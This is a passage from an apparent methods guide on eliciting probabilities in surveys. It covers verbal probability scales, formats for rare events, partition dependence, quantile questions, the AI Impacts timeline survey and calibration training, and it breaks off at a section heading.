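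Several official bodies now assign fixed probability ranges to set terms. Intelligence Community Directive 203 does this for American intelligence analysts and is the source of the unequal bands that Friedman and colleagues tested. British analysts have a "probability yardstick", and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has its own list for its reports. The table shows the main terms from each.

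| US directive | UK yardstick (approximate) | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: 0–5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |
| Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: 10–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 25–35% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: 40% to just under 50% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
| Likely: 55–80% | Likely or probable: 55–75% | Likely: 66–100% |
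| Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: 80–90% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: 95–100% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |

An event with a 40% chance is "unlikely" under the American directive, a "realistic possibility" on the British yardstick and "about as likely as not" to the IPCC. The lists also make poor answer options as they stand. The British ranges have gaps between them, so a person who thinks the chance is 50% has no option to tick. The IPCC's ranges overlap, so a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely". The American ranges have no gaps between them and overlap only at their shared edges, but they stop at 1% and 99%. None of the lists distinguishes a 0.5% chance from a 1 in a million chance.

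People who know one of these lists may misread the labels on another scale. Kestin and Soares labelled their 5–20% band "Unlikely", a word that means 20–45% under the American directive. An intelligence analyst who thinks an event has a 30% probability could tick that band by mistake if she reads the word before the numbers.

Printing the numbers beside the words reduces such errors, though the numbers alone may reduce them just as much. Mandel and Irwin (2023) showed 1,202 people probabilities as words, numbers, or both, and measured how well their readings agreed with an official scheme. Numbers, with or without words, beat words alone on all three measures of agreement. They also helped people tell low probabilities from high ones, and led fewer people to treat a statement as "fifty-fifty". Adding words to the numbers brought no further benefit. David Budescu and colleagues found a similar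 advantage for numbers in a 24-country study using sentences from IPCC reports. Readers who saw only the IPCC's terms pulled their estimates towards the middle of the scale, while those who saw the numerical range in the sentence came closer to what the IPCC meant.

These experiments tested people reading someone else's probability, but words may help more when people have to produce their own, as survey respondents do. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, 2013) describes a project with two cancer specialists in the Netherlands. The researchers needed almost 3,000 probabilities for a model to choose treatments for cancer of the oesophagus. They first asked the doctors to mark probabilities on a line labelled only 0, 0.5 and 1. The doctors said the line gave them little to go by, and when they marked several probabilities on the same line, they tended to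 space the marks attractively. The researchers also tried asking how many of 100 similar patients would have some feature, but this failed because the disease was too rare for the doctors to picture 100 such patients.

The researchers then put each question in plain words beside a vertical scale that had both numbers and phrases. They had run four studies to choose the phrases. In the first, people listed the expressions they commonly used, which produced seven favourites. Other people ranked the seven, then compared them in pairs, and the researchers used the comparisons to place each phrase on the number line:

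| Phrase (translated from Dutch) | Position |
|---|---|
| Certain | 100% |
| Probable | About 85% |
| Expected | About 75% |
| Fifty-fifty | 50% |
| Uncertain | About 25% |
| Improbable | About 15% |
| Impossible | 0% |

In the fourth study, people made the same decisions whether they received the probabilities in words or in numbers. On the finished scale, the researchers set the phrases near the numbers but not level with them, so that nobody would take a phrase as the exact equivalent of a number.

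With this scale, the two doctors gave 150 to 200 probabilities an hour. They said they thought in words when they were unsure and in numbers when they knew the subject well. They took "improbable" to mean 5% or less, because oncologists rarely tell a patient that anything is impossible. The numbers on the scale let them show what they meant. They also wanted another marker near 40%.

It is unclear how much of the speed came from the phrases, because the study had only two doctors and no comparison group. The researchers had also rewritten the questions and grouped related ones together, and the doctors had practised on the earlier methods. The scale had little room for probabilities very close to 0% or 100%. The doctors said they never wanted to give such probabilities, which may be true for tumour measurements, but experts assessing dam failures would want to.

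A label can also imply advice. "There is some chance" and "it is doubtful" can both describe a 20% probability, but only the first encourages people to prepare. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) reports experiments in which words conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than they conveyed the probability, and numbers did the reverse. A designer who wants a probability should therefore make the numbers prominent and treat words as optional.

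Any verbal labels should be piloted first, for example by showing people each phrase on its own and asking what number from 0 to 100 it suggests. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) gives language models this task with eleven phrases from "impossible" to "certain", and compares the results with published averages for people. The spread of answers matters as much as the average. If a quarter of the pilot group puts "unlikely" above 30%, it is a bad label for 5–20%.

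### Whether to offer "don't know"

A "don't know" option keeps people with no view out of the 40–60% band, but it also lets people who do have a view avoid the effort of stating it. Jon Krosnick and colleagues (2002) analysed experiments in household surveys about people's attitudes and found that offering a "no opinion" option did not improve the remaining answers. People were particularly likely to choose it near the end of a long questionnaire, which suggests that some of them were tired.

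A sensible compromise for experts is to list "I can't give a probability" separately from the bands and ask anyone who ticks it for a reason, because the organiser would respond differently to "the question is too vague" than to "this is outside my field". The organiser should also publish the share who ticked it. If 40 out of 100 experts decline to answer, the median describes only the other 60, who may have the strongest opinions.

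### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

Surveys usually explain the top and middle of the probability scale better than the bottom. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, told respondents what 0%, 50% and 100% mean. It described values between 0% and 50% only as meaning that the event is less likely to occur than not. A respondent who thinks something is extremely unlikely has to decide alone whether that means 5% or 0.0001%.

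A public survey that accompanied the 2022 tournament showed how much this can matter. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability of several disasters. Their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, both between the medians of the superforecasters and the experts.

The institute then questioned people from the same sample again, using a different format. It first showed them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning at some point in their life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then gave the chance of each disaster by filling in X in "1 in X".

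| Question | Median as a percentage | Median with examples and "1 in X" | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction by 2100 | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

One explanation is that asking for percentages had pushed the first answers up. As a percentage, 1 in 15 million is 0.0000067%, which hardly anyone would think to type. For many people, 1% is the smallest ordinary answer. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, gives an example in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, had said on a podcast that she was an optimist about the risk of AI causing human extinction. When the host asked whether she put the chance at zero, she replied, as Karger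 recalls it, "Not zero. Maybe like 15%." She seems to have used 15% to mean "low".

Research on rare events gives this explanation some support. *Coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events* describes how people often overestimate rare events when asked for a probability, but give them too little weight in repeated choices. Morris and the institute (2023) likewise note in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that people usually ignore tiny probabilities but exaggerate them once a question draws attention to them.

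The other explanation is that the examples lowered the second answers. Karger's team repeated the exercise without the rarest examples, and several people gave the lowest probability still on the list. They may have meant "as unlikely as anything you can name", in which case their number depended on which examples the list included.

The second set of answers is also hard to believe as a literal estimate. The respondents' median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 1 in 15 million. Mammal species typically last around a million years, which implies a natural extinction risk of roughly 1 in 13,000 over the same period. Humans are more numerous and widespread than most mammals, so their natural risk may well be lower. But the respondents' median was more than a thousand times lower than the mammal figure, and it was supposed to include the risks from nuclear war, engineered diseases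 and AI as well.

The survey can't show how much each cause contributed, because the institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time. The institute also asked people who had already answered once, and someone who has just said 5% may take a list of very rare events as a hint that 5% was too high.

*Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (2015) comes closer to separating the causes, though for more ordinary hazards. It reports three experiments in which people estimated the likelihood of low-probability hazards on scales such as "1 in x" and "x in 100,000". The choice of scale strongly affected the answers. Some people were also shown a set of comparison risks or a risk ladder, which is a list of known risks arranged from common to rare, against which they could place their own estimate. These comparisons did not reduce the effect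 of the scale. They did tend to reduce gross overestimates of rare events, and had less effect on estimates for more common ones.

Both the format and the examples probably moved the answers in the extinction survey. The experiments also give a reason to distrust lower estimates that follow examples of comparison risks. The examples lowered the numerical estimates, but the estimates agreed no better with people's ratings of the same risks on other scales, and there was no sign that people had become better at telling larger risks from smaller ones.

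An organiser could separate the effect of the format from the effect of the examples by randomly assigning people to four groups, with each person answering only once. Two groups would answer in percentages and two in the "1 in X" format, and one group in each pair would see the examples first. When Karger spoke in September 2024, the institute had not yet tried the new format on superforecasters or AI experts. Experts who had already thought about the question should move less than the public did, but the public's answers shifted several hundred thousand-fold, so even a much smaller effect could move experts' answers a long way.

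### Comparison risks, magnified scales and log-spaced bands

Comparisons can raise an estimate as well as lower it. In the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that a person in the United States dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000. He said the true figure was about 1 in 50,000. One guess proves little, but it shows how a comparison can help someone who knows which of two risks is larger but has no feel for the numbers.

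The comparisons have to cover the same period as the question. Mellers and colleagues give the annual risk of death in the United States as 1 in 3.5 million from terrorist attacks, 1 in 8 million from floods and 1 in 9 million from earthquakes. Over 75 years, the flood risk comes to about 1 in 107,000, so a survey about the year 2100 that used the annual figure would understate the flood risk by a factor of 75. One person's risk also differs from the chance of a single event that affects everyone. The chance that lightning kills a particular American this year is tiny, while the chance that it kills at least one is close to 100%.

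Familiar deaths may also bring vivid cases to mind. *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* reports that mock jurors gave more weight to the possibility that a DNA match was a coincidence when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would match. Runs of coin tosses avoid this problem because they don't involve victims, and their probabilities are exact.

Morris and the institute proposed asking people whether a risk is higher or lower than a comparison, such as a lightning strike, rather than asking for a number straight away. In a comment on Morris, Stan Pinsent suggested starting with the order of magnitude. Respondents would first say whether the chance was between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and so on, then narrow the range. He also suggested showing people what their answers imply. Someone who gives 1% to extinction from any disease and 0.8% to extinction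 from natural pandemics has implied that natural pandemics account for 80% of the extinction risk from disease, and may want to change one of the numbers.

Steven Woloshin, Lisa Schwartz and colleagues introduced a magnified probability scale in 2000. It is a line with a magnifying glass that enlarges the part between 0% and 1%, so respondents can mark 0.01% without typing any zeros. But the enlarged part may also lead respondents to think that low answers are normal, as the range of options did in the television experiment. Evidence that the scale works would have to show that estimates come closer to known frequencies, not just that they fall on average.

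Log-spaced bands solve the same problem with tick-boxes. Each band covers the same ratio, so 0.01–0.1% is as wide on the page as 1–10%. Forecasts of the 2022 mpox outbreak suggest some caution about this spacing. *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (2024) found that forecasts made on an ordinary scale concentrated on a single value as the answer approached, while those made on a logarithmic scale kept a long spread. The logarithmic forecasts scored better than three computer models, partly because the spread happened to cover the high numbers that occurred, but the researchers doubted that it reflected what people had meant to say. The scale measured a quantity, not a probability, but respondents could misjudge distances on log-spaced bands in the same way.

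Another problem with writing the bands as odds is that people judge an event less likely when its chance is written as 1 in 20 than as 10 in 200, as Denes-Raj and colleagues found. Someone trying to convey how dangerous an event feels might therefore choose different probabilities in the two formats. A fixed denominator, as in "x in 100,000", avoids mixing large and small numbers, but it needs decimals for probabilities below 1 in 100,000. Showing odds and percentages side by side lets respondents notice when an answer that feels right in one format looks wrong in the other.

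Organisers can choose between these tools by testing them on rare events whose frequency is known, such as deaths from falling objects. Karger said in 2024 that the institute was running a large experiment of this kind, led by Pavel Atanasov. Some formats gave more accurate answers in the early results, but only a few hundred people had made forecasts, and he did not know whether the difference would last. The format that works best for lightning deaths, which have a long record, may not work best for human extinction, which has no record. Karger suggests working up to extinction through intermediate questions, such as the chance that lightning will kill a random person fifty years from now.

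### A scale for an event between 0.001% and 20%

Suppose a pilot survey suggests that experts' probabilities for some disaster range from 0.001% to 20%. The highest is 20,000 times the lowest, so bands of equal width in percentage points would lump the smallest probabilities together. Five tenfold bands cover the range, and a further band at each end allows for answers outside it.

| Band, as odds | As a percentage | Example: heads in a row from a fair coin |
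|---|---|---|
| Rarer than 1 in 300,000 | Under 0.00033% | 20 heads (about 1 in 1 million) |
| 1 in 300,000 to 1 in 30,000 | 0.00033–0.0033% | 17 heads (1 in 131,072) |
| 1 in 30,000 to 1 in 3,000 | 0.0033–0.033% | 13 heads (1 in 8,192) |
| 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 300 | 0.033–0.33% | 10 heads (1 in 1,024) |
| 1 in 300 to 1 in 30 | 0.33–3.3% | 7 heads (1 in 128) |
| 1 in 30 to 1 in 3 | 3.3–33% | 3 heads (1 in 8) |
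| More likely than 1 in 3 | Over 33% | 1 head (1 in 2) |

The band edges begin with a 3 because few people would choose those numbers as answers. Popular answers such as 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10% then fall in the middle of a band on a log scale. Every band has one example, so the list doesn't favour either end. The bands have no verbal labels because "very unlikely" could describe at least five of the seven.

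The 3.3–33% band is too wide for most purposes because it puts 5% and 20% together. A second question can split it into 3.3–7%, 7–15% and 15–33%. The next band down can be split the same way, at 0.7% and 1.5%. The lowest band has no lower limit, so anyone who ticks it should get a blank, "1 in ___", and a separate box for "impossible". Otherwise an analyst would have to invent a limit.

Bands this wide are better coded by their geometric mean, the square root of the product of the two edges, than by their midpoint. For the band from 0.33% to 3.3%, the geometric mean is 1.05%, close to the popular answer of 1%, while the midpoint is 1.8%. With the geometric mean, a recorded value in the five middle bands is at most about 3.2 times too high or too low, and at most about 1.5 times after the second question. The example scale would record a belief of 0.001% as 2.5%, which is 2,500 times too high.

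After each answer, the form can show the chosen probability in both formats and let the respondent change it. If the organiser keeps both the first and final answers, they can see how often people change their answers after seeing the other format.

This scale could still push answers down, because four of its seven bands lie below 0.33%. To test this, the organiser can give a random half of the respondents a version that merges the bottom three bands into "rarer than 1 in 3,000" and offers the finer splits near the top from the start. Both versions have an edge at 1 in 30. If 30% of one half and 15% of the other put the risk above it, the organiser should publish both figures, because the difference shows how much the answers depend on the scale.

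## Dividing probability among ranges of an outcome

The formats described so far suit an event that either happens or doesn't. Questions about how high inflation will be next year, or when a new drug will reach patients, have many possible answers. Organisers often group those answers into ranges and ask each person to divide 100% among them. People with little information tend to spread their probability evenly over the ranges they are given, so the organiser's choice of ranges can affect the result.

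### Filling in ranges and stacking chips

Economists have for decades assigned probabilities to ranges of inflation and other variables in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York asks households a similar question about how their earnings will change over a year. The ten ranges in that question have edges at −12%, −8%, −4%, −2%, 0%, 2%, 4%, 8% and 12%, and the outer two are open-ended.

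Suppose a teacher puts 10% on her earnings falling by up to 2%, 50% on a rise of up to 2%, 30% on a rise of 2–4% and 10% on a rise of 4–8%. Adding these up from the lowest range gives a 10% chance that her earnings fall, a 60% chance that they fall or rise by less than 2%, and a 90% chance that they fall or rise by less than 4%. The total passes 50% between 0% and 2%. If her probability is spread evenly across that range, her median is four-fifths of the way along it, at 1.6%.

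The roulette method, also known as "chips and bins", lets the expert do the same task visually. She sees a grid with one column for each outcome range and stacks chips in the columns. With 20 chips, each stands for 5%. The stacks form a rough chart of her beliefs, and she can move chips until the shape looks right. According to *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (Falconer, Frank and colleagues, 2022), software such as SHELF and MATCH can fit a smooth curve to an expert's answers and display it immediately, which helps experts check them. The number of chips limits how small a probability the expert can give. An expert with 20 chips who believes a range has a 2% chance must give it either 0% or 5%.

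Stacking seems to help people report what they know. In Goldstein and Rothschild's *Lay understanding of probability distributions* (2014), 619 people recruited online watched 100 numbers between 1 and 10 flash past, each for 0.6 seconds. They then predicted what another 100 numbers from the same source would look like. Some stacked 100 virtual balls in ten columns, one for each possible value. Others answered direct questions, such as what the average would be, or the 90th value if all 100 were lined up from smallest to largest. The stacked answers were closer to the truth, both for individuals and for the group average, and the advantage held across ten measures. However, because each column stood for a single value, the experiment avoided the problem of where to put the edges between ranges.

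### Why splitting a range raises its total

Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich showed in 2003 that the probabilities people give can depend on the categories a question suggests. They asked some people for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than every other day next week, which suggests two possibilities, that it will or it won't. They asked others for the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven, one for each day. Across three questions of this kind, 49% of the people who saw the second wording split the probability evenly among the categories it suggests (giving 1/7 for the Sunday question), while 19% of those who saw the first wording gave that same answer.

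The usual explanation is that people start by giving every category the same probability, such as 20% each for five categories, and then adjust too little for what they know. Their answers therefore lean towards an even split across the categories they are given, a tendency called partition dependence.

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found this in five studies, which included questions about both continuous quantities and separate events. The effect was weaker when people knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it. Fox and Clemen concluded that other explanations, such as that naming an event brings it to mind or that people misunderstand vague categories, could not fully account for the results.

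A simple model captures the effect:

stated probability = *λ* × (1/*N*) + (1 − *λ*) × belief

Here *N* is the number of categories and *λ* is the weight the person gives to the even split, from 0 (she reports her belief exactly) to 1 (she ignores it). Suppose an engineer divides probability among five levels of flood damage to a town next year, from "none" to "catastrophic". She believes the chance of catastrophic damage is 2%. If *λ* is 0.3, she will state 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 2% = 7.4%, nearly four times her belief.

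The table shows what happens if the organiser changes the list while her beliefs and *λ* stay the same. The second version splits "catastrophic" into two levels, and she believes each has a 1% chance. The third version merges the other four levels.

| Level of damage | Belief | Five levels | "Catastrophic" split in two | "Catastrophic" or not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% | 47% | |
| Minor | 25% | 23.5% | 22.5% | |
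| Moderate | 10% | 13% | 12% | |
| Severe | 3% | 8.1% | 7.1% | |
| All four together | 98% | 92.6% | 88.6% | 83.6% |
| Catastrophic | 2% | 7.4% | 11.4% (5.7% + 5.7%) | 16.4% |

Splitting the category raises the total probability experts give it, because each half gets its own share of the even split. A yes-or-no question also pulls the answer towards 50%, because it has two categories. The first version is close to a real case, since experts in a 2025 Delphi study on AI risk considered five levels of severity.

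### How strong is the effect?

An organiser can estimate *λ* by giving two random halves of a group different lists of categories. Apart from chance, any difference between their average answers about the same event comes from the even-split term. In the flood example, "catastrophic" covers one category in five on the first list and two in six on the second. The totals differ by 4 points and the even-split shares differ by 13.3 points, so *λ* is 4/13.3, or 0.3.

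In 2024, Ding and Feldman repeated four of the 2003 studies with 603 Americans (*Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*). The table gives the median answer to each wording. The last column gives the *λ* that the difference in mean answers would imply.

| Event | Even split, two-way wording | Median | Even split, other wording | Median | Implied *λ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
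| Sunday is the hottest day | 50% | 23.75% | 14% | 15% | 0.15 |
| Michigan tops a seven-team lacrosse league | 50% | 20% | 14% | 15% | 0.08 |
| IBM's share price rises most out of 30 companies | 50% | 10% | 3% | 5% | 0.04 |
| The warmest day is a weekday | 50% | 60% | 71% | 71% | 0.47 |
| A job applicant gets an offer | 50% | 70% | 10% | 50% | 0.31 |

In Ding and Feldman's main test, every difference was statistically significant except the one for IBM, though the effects were generally smaller than in 2003. For the weekday question, dividing probability evenly among the days gives an answer above 50%, and people's answers rose accordingly. This rules out the idea that asking people to compare many possibilities simply makes them give lower numbers.

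The implied values of *λ* are rough, partly because many people who saw the two-way wording worked out the other split for themselves. Of the people who saw that wording, 41% gave Michigan a probability within about five points of 1/7, which makes the two groups more alike and *λ* look smaller. The applicant question is also hard to interpret, because everyone knew that the company would make offers to 10 of its 100 applicants, and an answer near 10% could be a sensible use of that fact. Even 1/7 is a reasonable answer for someone who knows nothing about next week's weather, since no day has an obvious advantage. But nothing makes an organiser's categories for levels of damage or ranges of inflation equally likely.

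The researchers also tested whether the wording changed people's choices. Participants in the 2003 study could take $10 for certain or a bet that paid $50 if one company's share price rose the most. When the wording suggested two possibilities, 23% took the bet, compared with 11% when it suggested thirty. In the repeat, the figures were 21% and 24%, and the difference was not statistically significant. The wording may change the numbers people state more than the choices they make. But the 2003 study paid some participants according to their choices, while the repeat paid everyone a fixed amount.

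*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (2023) presents a model of judgment that may explain why knowledge weakens the effect. In this model, people estimate a probability by recalling a limited number of cases and adding them to a starting assumption that all the categories are equally likely. If that assumption counts as one imaginary case for each of five categories, its weight is 5/15, or 0.33, for someone who recalls 10 cases, and 5/100, or 0.05, for someone who recalls 95. The model also implies that *λ* grows with the number of categories, so a value estimated on one list may not hold on a much longer one.

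### Inflation surveys and prediction markets

Inflation can move outside the ranges that a survey's designers expected. Christoph Becker, Peter Duersch, Thomas Eife and Alexander Glas studied this in the household panel of the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, when inflation was high. Many respondents put considerable probability in the top range, which has no upper limit. The average inflation rate calculated from the ranges diverged from the rate that people gave when asked for a single figure. A version of the question with more detail at high inflation rates brought the two rates closer together.

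Partition dependence may explain part of that change, since people who split probability evenly among the ranges will put more at the top when there are more ranges there. But the new ranges also let respondents be more specific about high inflation. With the old ranges, a respondent who expected 15% inflation could only choose "12% or more", and the analyst had to guess how high she expected inflation to be.

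Partition dependence also occurs in prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Traders who misjudge the probability can lose money, which should discourage careless answers. Sonnemann and colleagues (2013), in *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field*, found clear partition dependence in a laboratory market and in a field experiment on basketball and World Cup football. Prices in existing markets on economic statistics also fitted the pattern, but that evidence is weaker because the researchers did not choose the ranges. They accept that another theory might explain any one of their four results, but it would have to be a different theory each time, so partition dependence is the simpler explanation.

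### Asking for values instead of probabilities

Organisers can also fix the probability and ask for the value, for example "What rate of inflation do you think it is 90% likely to stay below?" The answer is called a quantile. Three or five quantiles describe a respondent's beliefs roughly as fully as a set of outcome ranges, and she sees no ranges that could influence her.

Quantiles also adjust to each person. Suppose a question about earnings has edges only at −12%, −6%, 0%, 6% and 12%. Someone who is sure of a rise between 0% and 6% will put 100% in one range, and the analyst can't tell where in that range she expects it to be. The same problem arises in the top range for someone who expects to earn at least 12% more. Quantiles would show what both people believe, though they leave out the far tails. If the highest quantile is 95%, it doesn't show how bad the worst 5% of outcomes might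 be, which may matter most for a catastrophe.

Eyting and Schmidt (2019), in *Belief Elicitation with Multiple Point Predictions*, found that the two formats gave different answers, although both should describe the same beliefs. In a laboratory experiment with five quantities, some participants divided probability among ranges. Others made several guesses about each quantity, with different penalties for guessing too high and too low. If the penalty for guessing too low is nine times the penalty for guessing too high, the best guess is the value with a 90% chance of not being exceeded, so the researchers could work out quantiles without mentioning probabilities.

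Participants who used ranges were overconfident, giving distributions that were too narrow. The guesses showed no sign of overconfidence, but for some quantities they were too high or too low overall. This bias was smaller with ranges. People who knew little about a quantity were more accurate with ranges, while well-informed people with differing information were more accurate with guesses. Eyting and Schmidt suggest that the edges of the ranges acted as hints for people who knew little. Participants who made guesses also finished faster and tended to rate the task more favourably.

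Partition dependence pulls people toward an even split over the ranges, which can narrow a distribution as well as widen it, depending on where the ranges lie. If someone thinks inflation could be anywhere from −5% to 15%, but most of the ranges lie between 0% and 4%, an even split will make her seem surer than she is that inflation will be near 2%.

Zhu, Petrov and colleagues made a larger comparison in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, presented in 2024. In a series of surveys, they asked 1,147 people recruited online questions such as how many roubles a US dollar would buy on 31 May 2024. In one format, people divided 100% among five ranges, from "less than 80" to "95 or more". In the other, people gave the values they thought the rate had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of staying at or below.

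| Measure | Ranges | Quantiles |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between a person's accuracy in the first and fifth surveys | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Share of the variation in accuracy in those surveys that the three surveys in between could explain | 17% | 66% |
| Consistency of scores within a set of six questions (Cronbach's alpha, at most 1) | 0.06–0.56 | 0.54–0.76 |

An organiser who wants to find the best forecasters should therefore prefer quantiles, as Zhu and colleagues recommend. But the study does not show that quantiles are more accurate, because the researchers scored the two formats with different rules, and a person can be consistently wrong. Part of the difference between the formats may come from the hints that ranges give. Someone who knows nothing about the rouble can infer from the options that the rate is probably between 80 and 95, so her score will be close to an economist's. Without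 that hint, her quantiles could be far off, and her score would then reflect how little she knows.

Quantiles also confuse some people. The values should never fall as the percentages rise, because a 25% chance of staying below 80 roubles rules out a 50% chance of staying below 70. Some participants gave values that fell, or that rose and then fell, perhaps because they were trying to draw a bell curve. A form can catch these mistakes as people type, and can restate each answer in words, such as "You think there is a 1 in 4 chance that the rate will be 80 or less."

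### When AI will match people, asked two ways

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016, uses both formats for questions about timing. Its best-known question is about when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the fixed-years version, researchers give the probability that this will happen within stated numbers of years. In the fixed-probabilities version, they give the number of years until the probability reaches stated levels, such as 50%. AI Impacts randomly assigns each person to one version for the whole survey to avoid confusion, according to its *FAQ*.

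Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, reported that two forms of the question produced very different answers in the first survey in 2016. Researchers who gave a number of years put the 50% point a median of 40 years away, while those who gave a probability for 40 years gave a median of 30%.

These two medians should agree. If half the researchers think the probability reaches 50% within 40 years, then half must put the probability by year 40 at 50% or more, so the median for that year should be 50%. The choice of average can't explain a 20-point gap, and random assignment makes it unlikely that the two groups held very different views.

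Partition dependence does not explain the gap either. A yes-or-no question about year 40 pulls answers towards 50%, and with earlier dates on the list, an even split would give the first 40 years more than half of the probability. Both effects would raise the 30%. The fixed-probabilities version may have pulled answers towards earlier dates, because asking when the probability will reach 50% suggests that it will. A researcher who thinks there is only a 40% chance that machines will ever reach this level cannot answer correctly unless the form accepts "never".

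AI Impacts has kept both versions in its later surveys and points out the difference when it reports results. That is better than choosing one, but a forecast that pools the two groups depends partly on how many people saw each version, so publishing the two results side by side is more informative. Because no one answers in both formats, the surveys can't show whether individual researchers would contradict themselves or notice the conflict and settle on one answer.

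### Limiting the effect of the ranges

As with bands, the most direct check is to give random halves of the group different ranges that share an edge. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 15 points, the organiser would need about 220 people in each half for an 80% chance of detecting the 4-point difference in the flood example. An organiser with only a few experts can run the test on a larger group first.

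An analyst who has estimated *λ* can reverse the model and calculate the belief as (stated − *λ*/*N*)/(1 − *λ*). For the engineer, this gives (7.4% − 6%)/0.7 = 2%. But for rare events, the correction is sensitive to errors in *λ*. If her *λ* were really 0.2, she would have stated 5.6%, and an analyst who assumed 0.3 would calculate a belief of −0.6%. It is safer to use the correction to show how far a group's average might be off than to adjust one person's answer.

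Asking for quantiles before showing any ranges keeps the ranges from influencing those answers. Quantiles from a pilot survey can also help an organiser choose ranges that a typical respondent would find about equally likely. In the model, the error in a stated probability is *λ* × (1/*N* − belief), so it disappears when the belief equals 1/*N*. Equally likely ranges can't work for a catastrophe that most people rate at 2%, because there would have to be fifty of them. A separate question in one of the formats for very small probabilities works better there, although its scale also influences answers.

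If people answer in both formats, the organiser can check whether their answers agree. Suppose an economist says inflation is 90% likely to stay below 6%, but later puts 25% on the ranges above 6%. Her first answer implies a 10% chance of inflation above 6%, and her second implies 25%. The form can show her both figures and let her choose the one closer to what she believes.

Close agreement is weaker evidence if one question comes straight after the other, because people may repeat their first answer. For surveys that experts complete alone, *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* (Prava and colleagues, 2016) models each stated probability as a mixture of the expert's belief, the even split and the answers to earlier questions. Putting unrelated questions between the two formats, and reversing their order for half the respondents, makes it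 easier to tell whether an expert made the same judgment twice or copied the first answer.

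## Training people to give calibrated probabilities

Even a well-designed form can't help experts who put the wrong probabilities on what they know. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Each official estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true, such as "NATO's members spend more money on defense than the rest of the world combined". Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them did worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. The statements they rated as likelier were true more often, so they had some knowledge, but 96% of them would have scored better if they had been less certain about every answer.

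### How the training works

In calibration training, people answer many questions with known answers and give a probability that each answer is right. The trainer groups the answers by confidence and shows how many in each group were right. Someone may discover that only 65% of her answers in the 80% group were right. *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments* suggests that she should then report 65% whenever she feels 80% confident. She tries this on new questions, checks the results and adjusts again.

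Feedback seems to improve calibration more consistently when it breaks down people's results by confidence level. Kelly and Mandel (2024) review the research in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*. Several studies found that comparing people's confidence with their results improved calibration, though a few found no benefit. Giving people only the correct answers and a total score has had less consistent effects, and in one study it turned overconfidence into underconfidence.

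Some courses add exercises in which people question their own answers. One is the equivalent bet test, which applies the betting definition of probability. A person who says she is 80% sure imagines two ways to win $1,000: being right, or spinning a wheel that pays out 80% of the time. If she would rather spin the wheel, 80% is too high, and she lowers it until she has no preference. Another is the premortem, in which she assumes her answer is wrong, explains why, and then decides whether to change it.

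A reasoning module also teaches people how to make better estimates. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes the Good Judgment Project's module, which taught forecasters to start from a base rate, meaning how often similar events have happened before. The module also covered averaging independent estimates, using statistical models, revising a forecast as evidence arrives, and common biases such as overconfidence.

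In September 2011, forecasters estimated the probability of a lethal confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters began near 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. In December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored worse on this question than untrained people working alone, which shows why trainers need many questions to judge whether a method works.

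### Fast learning that does not always carry over

In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people 11 sessions of 200 questions, with detailed feedback after each session. Their calibration improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with three sessions showed the same pattern. In both experiments, the improvement carried over to only some other tasks. Training in the longer experiment helped modestly on several related tasks and not at all on two others. The two experiments trained only 24 people in total, so they are a weak guide to how much a typical expert would improve.

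Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) suggest that people may be fairly good at sensing how much they know but poor at translating this into a number. This could explain why they learn so quickly, because one table of results may be enough to correct the translation. It could also explain the limited transfer, if the same feeling of confidence should be translated as 80% on one kind of question but only 65% on another.

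### An hour of training in four forecasting tournaments

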